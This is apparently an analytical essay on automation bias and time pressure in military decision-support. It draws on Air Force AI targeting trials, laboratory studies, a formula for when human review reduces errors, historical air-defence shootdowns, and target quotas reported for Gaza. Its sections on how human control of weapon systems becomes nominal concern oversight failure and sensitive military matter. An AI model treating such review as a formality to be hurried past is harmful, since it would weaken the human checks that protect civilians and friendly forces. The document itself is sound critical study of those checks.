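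The second trial, in the summer of 2025, was about matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the human team took about 16 minutes to produce three. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reported that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Claude added that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might choose a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for clouds that would block its sensor.

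The U.S. Air Force says the software was about as accurate as people. Its *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. One person spending ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to look at them all. Officers need to check only the options they might use, but they first have to find those options among the thousands produced.

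In the third trial, in September 2025, the software drew up complete plans for operations that combined several kinds of force. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that it took under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario used, and that the result comes from the best of several tools. The simulation also did not fully include the weather, which had caused trouble in the second trial. Staff added some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields.

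The trials continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered another round in September.

These results are good evidence that software can produce plans quickly, and that the best software can produce better plans than people working in an unfamiliar situation. They don't show how many of the invalid plans an officer would catch, because the figures measure only how plans are made. An officer who spends 19 minutes making a plan also learns the situation, whereas one who receives a finished plan after a minute has to learn it while checking. A force could give the officer the 18 minutes saved to learn the situation, so if it uses them to strike sooner, it has chosen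 to put the check under time pressure.

### Why the findings on time pressure conflict

Outside the military, researchers have tested deadlines more directly, but their results seem to disagree. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They cite Rice and colleagues' *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) as evidence that people depend more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) as evidence that they depend on it less.

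This conflict may come partly from how later papers describe the experiments. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either unaided or with an automated aid. In the first experiment, people saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image, and the shorter deadline reduced performance with or without the aid. In the second, the advice came after their own inspection, and the shorter deadline reduced performance only for people without the aid. Rieger and Manzey don't say in their summary that reliance fell. Salatino and colleagues even cite the paper as evidence that people agreed with many incorrect recommendations.

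Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* comes closest to measuring how well people check a machine's advice. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each automated recommendation for assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary of the study, participants detected fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds.

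Hua and colleagues found that people relied more on a machine's answer when they had less time, but found no clear increase in missed errors. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8 per cent after 10 seconds.

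When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every time limit. Their accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting value with a 2-second limit and by 31 per cent with a 10-second limit, but this difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier version with an easier set of faces also found no significant effects.

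### Experts against a countdown

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who may have little skill to lose. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

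Seeing the AI's estimate made the experts more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often an expert was first on the right side of 25 per cent tumour cells, a threshold used in genetic testing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, about 7 per cent. In another 29, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the right one.

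Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each case. But when the experts followed the AI to the wrong side, they ended up further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it. The countdown also slightly raised the average weight they gave the AI's estimate, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

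With only 19 cases in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference in frequency. No group looked at the images twice without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two looks at a difficult image. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from a large caseload rather than a countdown. The same is true of an air-defence crew working through a queue of drones.

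### What could explain the split

Hurried people may change their answers more often without trusting the machine any more. Their first answers are worse, so they disagree with an accurate machine more often and have more occasions to switch. Hua and colleagues explain their result this way. A higher rate of switching is therefore not proof of automation bias. If haste has made an operator less reliable than the machine, the operator is right to give the machine more weight.

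How much effort checking takes probably matters as well. In the second luggage experiment, people had already inspected the image when the advice arrived, so they had their own judgement to compare with it. If the advice comes first, a hurried person can skip the inspection. In a missile warning, the advice usually does come first, because the label is already on the screen when the officer first looks at the track.

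Harder tasks make people rely more on advice. In the face experiment, people switched to the system's answer in about 30 per cent of trials when they had only guessed at first, and in 7 per cent when they had felt sure. This pattern held whether the system was right or wrong. A deadline may therefore have little effect on an easy task, which people can do in the time allowed, but a large effect on a task that was already difficult.

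Expertise seems to protect people somewhat. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that contradictory findings on automation bias come partly from differences in tasks and users that researchers did not describe well enough. They note that overloaded people sometimes accept whatever the machine recommends and sometimes stop using it. The same pressure could therefore produce automation bias in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another.

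Stakes are the hardest factor to reproduce. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted an AI adviser's moral judgement, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But they were responding to a moral argument, and an officer may trust a radar label much more. Fear could also make a crew trust a machine too much or too little. A crew that expects an attack may believe a false alarm or, as Kahn and colleagues say of the USS Vincennes in 1988, reject a correct identification of an airliner.

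When a machine is more reliable, its remaining errors can also be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Most machines in laboratory studies err often enough to keep people suspicious, but an operator might go months without seeing a good military system fail.

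In 2023, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* described how time pressure affects people using AI assistance as an open question. The later experiments suggest that it makes people modestly more likely to follow the machine. They also suggest that people miss some of its errors more often, or that those errors do more damage, but the evidence for this is thinner and hardly any of it comes from soldiers. A larger and more consistent problem is that people are often poor at correcting a machine even when they have time. In the face experiment, people with ten seconds and the system's advice were right 79.8 per cent of the time, while the system alone was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

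### When review reduces the number of errors

A human check can therefore make the results worse, and simple arithmetic shows when it does. Suppose that a share e of the machine's recommendations is wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of these errors, but they also wrongly overturn a share f of the correct recommendations. The share of wrong decisions after review is:

(1 − c)·e + f·(1 − e)

Without review it would have been e. So review reduces the number of errors only if:

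c·e > f·(1 − e)

The left side represents the errors reviewers remove, and the right side represents the errors they add. Suppose 50 of the machine's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers overturn 1 per cent of the 950 correct ones.

| | No review | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors that remain | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
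| Total errors | 50 | about 30 | about 55 |

Reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if they catch more than 19 per cent of the machine's errors. Those who catch 60 per cent remove far more errors than they add, while a catch rate of only 10 per cent leaves more errors than there would have been without reviewers.

The break-even point rises quickly as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly overturn. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewers would have to catch 99 per cent of the errors to break even. If fewer than 10 were wrong, they could not reduce the total number of errors even by catching every error, unless they also overturned fewer correct recommendations.

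In the face experiment, human review failed this test. In 1,000 trials, the system alone would have made about 77 errors, while people using its advice made about 211. They must have rejected at least 14 per cent of its correct answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. But these people were untrained, were judging strangers' faces, and were right only 65 per cent of the time without the system. A trained officer with information that the machine lacks may catch errors that longer study of the same screen would not reveal.

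Haste can affect both c and f. A hurried reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and adds none, so the total stays at 50. A reviewer who no longer trusts the machine may reject recommendations more or less at random, which makes c equal to f. Random rejection reduces the number of errors only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. The aid can also weaken the reviewer's own judgement. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that people doing an air traffic control task made more errors when given a wrong recommendation than when given none.

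The formula covers only the recommendations that reach a reviewer. If the machine fails to detect a missile and displays nothing, the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject. Automation bias also includes missing a threat because the machine did not flag it, but the experiments with cadets and the public could not measure this error because participants could correct an answer only when they received advice.

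### Weighting the errors by their cost

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose that all 1,000 recommendations are to attack. Each of the machine's errors is then an attack on the wrong target, with a cost A. Each correct recommendation that a reviewer overturns is a real target missed, with a cost M. Review is worth having if:

c·e·A > f·(1 − e)·M

The reviewers who catch only 10 per cent of the errors prevent 5 wrongful attacks and miss 9.5 real targets. They increase the total number of errors, but they still do more good than harm if a wrongful attack is more than 1.9 times as bad as a missed target. This will often be true for buildings on a target list, because a building attacked by mistake may be full of families, and a real target will usually still be there after a second look.

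Review can do more harm than good when a missile is approaching a ship. Failing to fire may mean losing the ship and its crew, and there may be no second chance. If a missed missile were ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, even the reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors would do more harm than good. They would prevent 30 wrongful shots but miss 9.5 missiles, which would be as bad as 95 wrongful shots. If the wrongful shot might hit an airliner with 300 people on board, the two errors would be much closer in harm, and review could be worth having again.

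Review also takes time, and any harm from the delay belongs on the right-hand side of the formula, together with M. Waiting an hour to attack an empty depot may do no harm. In the worked example of the missile at 900 m/s, the decision window was 11 seconds, so a 12-second check would come too late even if the reviewer reached the right answer.

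## What went wrong when air-defence crews had seconds to decide?

Unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, air-defence crews have to fear an incoming missile. Investigators have reconstructed how some crews came to shoot down aircraft that posed no threat. One crew disregarded correct data on its own screens, another accepted a wrong label, and a third did not know that its identification equipment was faulty.

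### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The shootdown is the best documented of these cases because the ship's Aegis system recorded what its radar measured and many of the buttons its operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

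The ship had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. When one of its guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

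The time available depends on when one starts counting. The radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, and the first missile hit it seven minutes and eight seconds later. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, judged that the captain really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was about ten miles away.

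Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian airway and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew believed it was an F-14 diving towards them.

The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 because of a misread transponder signal. Military aircraft can answer an electronic query in a mode that airliners don't use. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that received replies did not follow the track automatically. It stayed set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The supervisor saw a military code once and announced a possible F-14. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

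The belief that it was diving is harder to explain. The table compares the recorded altitudes with those that crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the recordings | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 nautical miles | 7,000 ft | 8,000 to 9,000 ft |
| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 ft | 9,000 ft, and some recalled a descent |
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft and 11,000 ft |
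| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 6,000 to 10,000 ft |

Fogarty concluded that the captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer who coordinated the air picture began calling out that the aircraft was descending. He may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his screen. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Some of the memories certainly came from later. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

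In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, the international relations scholars Bode and Watts favour another explanation. Early in the flight, the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the old number passed to an American aircraft far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. The recordings show that one operator selected a track 4474, about 110 miles from the ship, for five seconds. But Fogarty found no sign that the data link had confused two aircraft under the airliner's final number.

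Several people could have prevented the shot. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a small readout in front of him, but accepted the shouted reports. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The admiral commanding the task force was in Bahrain and had no live data link to check what the aircraft was. He agreed to the engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

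About 18 miles away, sailors on the frigate USS Sides read the civilian code and took the aircraft for a regular passenger flight. They remembered telling this to the officer in charge of their control room, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft harmless. But his decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

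The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, and Crist thought the report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely because, even with correct data, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying straight at his ship. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, he argued, and an attacker might use a civilian code or airway as cover.

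All three concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. Crist censured the air-warfare adviser for passing on reports without checking them, but the defence secretary ordered the censure withdrawn after Crowe objected.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. This time the error began in the machine, and the crews acted on it. Bode and Watts reconstruct both cases from a British accident summary, a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, and the work of Army researchers.

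Patriot's software labels each track by comparing its flight path and other features with stored profiles. The Tornado matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed a missile was heading for them. The profile covered the many such missiles in the world, although Iraq was known to have only some of them. A narrower profile might have excluded the Tornado, but narrowing a profile also raises the risk of missing a real missile that flies a little differently.

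The crew had about one minute. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, received no reply and fired. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The causes British investigators listed included the classification rules, the crew's training, the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery operating by itself. They noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

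Bode and Watts give less detail about the F/A-18, but name wrong classification as a major factor there too. A reporter travelling with Patriot units described screens that showed ballistic missiles where there were none, or labelled American aircraft as missiles. On 25 March a battery had locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery.

The Defense Science Board observed that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation and crews who trusted the software. The Army had prepared its crews for a saturation attack, in which stopping to check each track could be fatal. But Patriot fired in only 11 engagements during the campaign, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, and much of the air traffic was friendly.

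John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, writes that new rules meant to correct the problem required crews to get Air Force permission before firing. This "took Patriot out of the fight", he writes, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for such a request.

### What automation had done to the Patriot crews

According to Bode and Watts, Hawley argues that the problem began well before the crew had to decide, when automation left Patriot operators with a small but very difficult job. The software handled ordinary tracks, so the operators mostly watched. People lose concentration when they watch a machine that seldom requires them to act, and Hawley's team counted this lack of vigilance among the main causes of the shootdowns. In a large attack, the same operators would have too much to do. Either way, they had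 little practice at the decisions they would need to make when the software failed.

The Army made this worse between the wars by reducing the training and experience of Patriot crews, because it was so pleased with the system's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's success in that war was doubtful. Official figures credited it with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, but a congressional inquiry put the share at less than 9 per cent.

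Commanders also knew before the 2003 war that the software sometimes mislabelled tracks. Hawley and a colleague write that the Army treated this as a software problem that would soon be fixed, and did not tell crews enough about it. Even an alert operator has little reason to question a label without knowing that the software sometimes labels aircraft as missiles.

Hawley concludes that reliable human supervision of such a system is "an unreasonable performance expectation". A force can satisfy a requirement for human control, he writes, with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". His evidence comes from one weapon, but he knew it well, and his argument explains why a crew could have lacked the knowledge to supervise it even with a full minute to decide.

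### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 missile launcher shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on the highest alert for retaliation. The Iranian general responsible for the unit said his crews had received several warnings of approaching cruise missiles.

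According to his account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to ask for permission to fire. The call did not get through, because of jamming or heavy traffic, and the operator had about ten seconds to decide. With the link down, nobody outside the launcher could have stopped the shot.

This case is less certain than that of the Vincennes, because Bode and Watts's account relies mostly on press reports and official statements from the first days after the shootdown, and Iranian officials at first denied that any missile was involved. Iranian investigators later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, which therefore gave the wrong direction for the airliner's approach. Bode and Watts think the launcher was probably in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly too differently for the software to have confused them.

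Iran blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this holds the person at the bottom of the chain of command responsible and leaves out the people who designed and deployed the system. A Tor launcher often works without a connection to the wider air-defence network, so its crew may have no list of the civilian flights nearby. The same was probably true of the Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was operating alone in a field, and its crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

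### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

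The cruiser's crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. American aircraft had struck Houthi targets a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. People on the Gettysburg also thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

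Their equipment did little to correct them. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently, and so had Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

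The people on watch did not know the identification system was faulty, and according to TWZ nobody had properly reported its failures up the chain of command. The Gettysburg's crew treated a missing label as meaningful. This differs from the Patriot crews' mistake, because the Patriot software had given the Tornado a false label.

The captain could have held fire, and officers on the carrier could have ordered him to. At 11:25 pm Universal Time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile had been. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer supervising the battle for the strike group gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

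Neither outlet reports how many seconds the captain had to decide on the first shot, but the investigators did not accept lack of time as an excuse. They called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. In its summary, quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the strike group. The Gettysburg had worked with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

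The Navy removed the captain in January 2025. It found that the identification fault affected other ships, and said it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

### Friendly losses in the 2026 Iran war

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, during the first days of the war. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, gives no cause for the shootdowns. One of the pilots was shot down again over Iran about a month later, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*. These reports establish the losses, but not how much time the Kuwaiti crews had, what their screens showed or whether the weapons were in automatic mode.

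On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles in the area. The pilot ejected and survived. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting", the term the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire". The investigation is still open. The shot came from an aircraft, not from an air-defence crew on a ship or on the ground.

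### Sorting the causes

The four best-known cases share several causes, but in different proportions. The table leaves out the Kuwaiti shootdowns because nobody has published their causes.

| | Iran Air 655 | Patriot, 2003 | Ukraine 752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 min 40 s for the captain, during a gunfight | About 1 min for the Tornado | About 10 s | No published figure |
| Wrong or missing data | One misread military code; the altitude data were correct | Aircraft labelled as missiles; no reply to the query | Radar misaligned | Identification system faulty, data link degraded |
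| Training | Adequate overall, but one key officer lacked experience | Crews taught to trust the system | Probably poor, according to outside experts | Little practice with the strike group |
| Communication | False reports unchecked; the Sides's doubts never reached the captain | Battery operating by itself | Call for permission failed | Fault not passed on; no prompt cease-fire order |
| Expectation of attack | Gunfight, intelligence warnings, F-14s nearby | Crew prepared for missile attacks | Warnings of cruise missiles | Houthi attack that night |

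Every one of these crews expected an attack, and with good reason. Expectation can change how people should read even correct evidence. In terms of odds:

odds of an attacker after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence from an attacker ÷ chance of this evidence from an airliner)

In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. A crew relying on this record would start with odds of about 62 to 1 that a challenged aircraft from Iran was military. If, for illustration, a steady climb is ten times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker, seeing one would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, still in favour of an attacker. A crew that started with even odds would see the same climb and put the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of an airliner.

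But the record of challenges was a poor starting point because ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. Crowe was right that the correct altitude might not have changed the captain's mind, but that may have been partly because the crew's expectations were too strong.

The airliner's silence was weak evidence that it was hostile. Its pilots were busy climbing and talking to air traffic control, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the emergency frequency. Five of the nine warnings went out on the military distress channel, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. If an airliner is about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, nine unanswered warnings are barely stronger evidence than one. Rogers still listed the lack of an answer among his reasons for firing.

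### Would more seconds have helped?

None of these aircraft was attacking, so each crew faced a deadline only because it had misidentified the aircraft. A Patriot crew that recognises a Tornado has no reason to hurry. If they mistake it for a missile aimed at their own radar, they believe they have a minute to fire or take cover. Because of this mistake, they need to check the identification but think they have no time to do so. From inside the control room, they cannot distinguish this pressure from that of a real attack.

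The case for more time is strongest in Tehran. The operator tried to consult a superior, which suggests doubt or at least a wish to follow procedure, and ten seconds left little chance to try again. With another minute, the operator might have got through. Even if the connection had stayed down, the airliner would have kept climbing, which a cruise missile approaching its target would not be expected to do.

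Another minute with the same information might not have changed the Patriot crew's decision to shoot down the Tornado. The system had mislabelled the aircraft, the aircraft did not answer the identification query, and the crew had learned to trust the system. More time would have helped if they had used it to ask someone with a wider view of the airspace, but the battery was working alone.

Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was about ten miles away. At 380 knots, this gave him about 95 more seconds. During that time he received the false reports that the aircraft was diving, so his information was worse than it had been at 20 miles.

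The crew were short of attention more than time. The adviser could have checked the altitude in a couple of seconds, and at least 20 seconds passed between the first false report and the decision. But he was also reporting to headquarters by radio, while the captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude. If Crowe was right that no radar data could have shown the aircraft was harmless, the crew needed someone to identify it by sight, and no American fighter was in position to do so.

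On the Gettysburg, a short delay might have saved the second jet from the near miss. The first sign of a mistake came at about the time of the first attack, roughly a minute before the second, and a cease-fire order within that minute might have prevented the second launch. The first shot had older causes, and the Navy had weeks to repair the identification system, or at least to tell the people on watch that it was unreliable.

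Extra seconds therefore help most when a crew has a reason to doubt what it sees and can consult another person or sensor. Otherwise, the crew may only use the time to become more certain of a mistaken belief.

### Bode and Watts on "meaningless" control

Bode and Watts use these accidents to argue that human control of air-defence weapons has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, control lacks significance because operators cannot deliberate, given the systems' speed, complexity and demands on them. Second, control has come to mean less over time, as militaries have automated one task after another and left people a smaller part in each decision.

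Bode and Watts catalogue automated features in 28 air-defence systems and analyse the shootdowns by the Vincennes and Patriot systems, as well as those of Ukraine 752 and the Malaysia Airlines flight. They conclude that an operator needs to understand how the system chooses its targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. They argue that militaries have operated for decades without ensuring these conditions, and that this has created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable.

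The first sense describes the Tehran operator's ten seconds well and the Patriot crews' position fairly well, but it fits the Vincennes less well. Rogers had several minutes, postponed the shot once and turned the firing key himself. His decision had every outward feature of human control, but it went wrong because his crew gave him false information while the machine had the right data. Bode and Watts attribute this to the difficulty people have in working with complex machines. That is plausible, since the altitude appeared only on small readouts, but tired and frightened people also misreport what they see on simple equipment.

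The second sense needs evidence from more than one date. Their best evidence of this kind is the history of Patriot, whose crews lost training and experience as the Army grew more confident in the software. Their catalogue shows that automated features are widespread, but not how carefully operators made decisions before those features were introduced.

Militaries have responded to these failures. The US Army called the rate of friendly shootdowns in 2003 "unacceptable", and the new permission rule restored some human control, though it somewhat weakened the defence. Bode and Watts argue that such changes did not address whether armed forces should keep automating these systems at all. The Gettysburg shootdown, almost four years after their study, lends some support to their argument, because known weaknesses in identifying friendly aircraft had again gone uncorrected until a crew fired.

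### Why accidents can't show how often control fails

Militaries investigate when a crew shoots down an airliner, but they seldom look as closely when a crew shoots down a real missile, even if the crew approved the shot without reading the system's label for the target. When the target turns out to be hostile, a lucky decision looks the same from outside as a careful one. The investigated cases can therefore show how control fails, but not how often.

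The Patriot figures come closest to an error rate, with two wrongful shootdowns in 11 engagements (18 per cent). That is so few engagements that, from statistical uncertainty alone, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also excludes every friendly aircraft that flew past a Patriot battery without being fired on. In some of those cases, crews may have correctly rejected a false label, and those decisions would be the best evidence that human control works.

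The same gap makes causes hard to weigh, because judging whether a habit causes accidents requires knowing how common it is when nothing goes wrong. If crews accepted the machine's label without checking it in 90 per cent of all engagements, about 90 per cent of accidents would involve an unchecked label even if checking made no difference. The identification fault on the Gettysburg also affected other American ships, so the fault alone cannot explain why the Gettysburg fired.

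Hindsight also biases investigators. They know that the aircraft was harmless, so the clues that pointed that way stand out to them, while the crew had to pick those clues out from many others. Investigators may also have interests to protect. The American reviewers of the Vincennes case placed much of the blame on Iran, and the Navy withheld the names and punishments of those responsible for the Gettysburg shootdown.

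Counting only wrongful shots also leaves out cases where crews failed to fire at a real threat. In May 1987 the captain of the American frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi fighter approach and decided not to engage it. Two missiles hit his ship and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first, and Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired 14 months later. A rule strict enough to prevent the shooting down of Iran Air 655 might have led to the loss of another ship.

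Routine records contain some of the missing evidence. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft and shot down no airliners. Only two of those aircraft were commercial, so the record is weak evidence of how well crews recognised airliners. A useful estimate would require logs from uneventful engagements as well as disasters, including the time each crew spent on a track and the cases in which somebody rejected a wrong label.

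## Why does review get shorter in offensive targeting, where no missile is coming in?

Review gets shorter in offensive targeting mainly because software has sped up finding targets much more than checking them. Unlike a crew under missile attack, a headquarters planning air strikes can usually wait, because a bunker or depot will still be there the next day. But commanders who want more strikes, or earlier ones, have little left to speed up except the checking.

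### How faster target-finding squeezes the check

A decision-support system for targeting takes in data such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and older intelligence files. It detects objects in the images, or scores people and places by how closely they resemble known targets, then ranks the results. Some systems also suggest a weapon. A person then approves or rejects each result.

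When analysts searched for targets by hand, the search took longer than the review. Suppose that finding a target takes ten hours and reviewing it takes 30 minutes. The review is then about 5 per cent of the total, and shortening it saves little time. If software cuts the search to one minute, the same 30 minutes becomes 97 per cent of the total. A faster search would then save almost no time, so a commander who wants to strike sooner will look to shorten the review.

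*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on two investigations of the war in Gaza by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The first, from 2023, concerned Gospel, a system that recommends sites to bomb. Sources in the Israeli army's targeting division said that their output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At that rate, the division would produce 730 times as many targets in a year. Unless the number of reviewers grew as much, they would have less time for each target.

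One source compared the work to a factory, complained of having no time to study a target in depth, and said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

A quota of this kind limits how many targets a reviewer has time to reject. Suppose that a reviewer needs two minutes to approve a target and ten to reject one, because a rejection needs an explanation. The shift lasts eight hours and the quota is 200 approved targets. The approvals take 400 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes for eight rejections. If a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer should reject about 21 of the 208. Even a reviewer who recognised all 21 would have to approve 13 of them to meet the quota.

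The risk of blame also encourages shorter review. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrules the software will answer personally if that turns out badly, whereas one who follows it can blame the software. They also suspect that junior staff copy superiors who don't scrutinize its advice closely.

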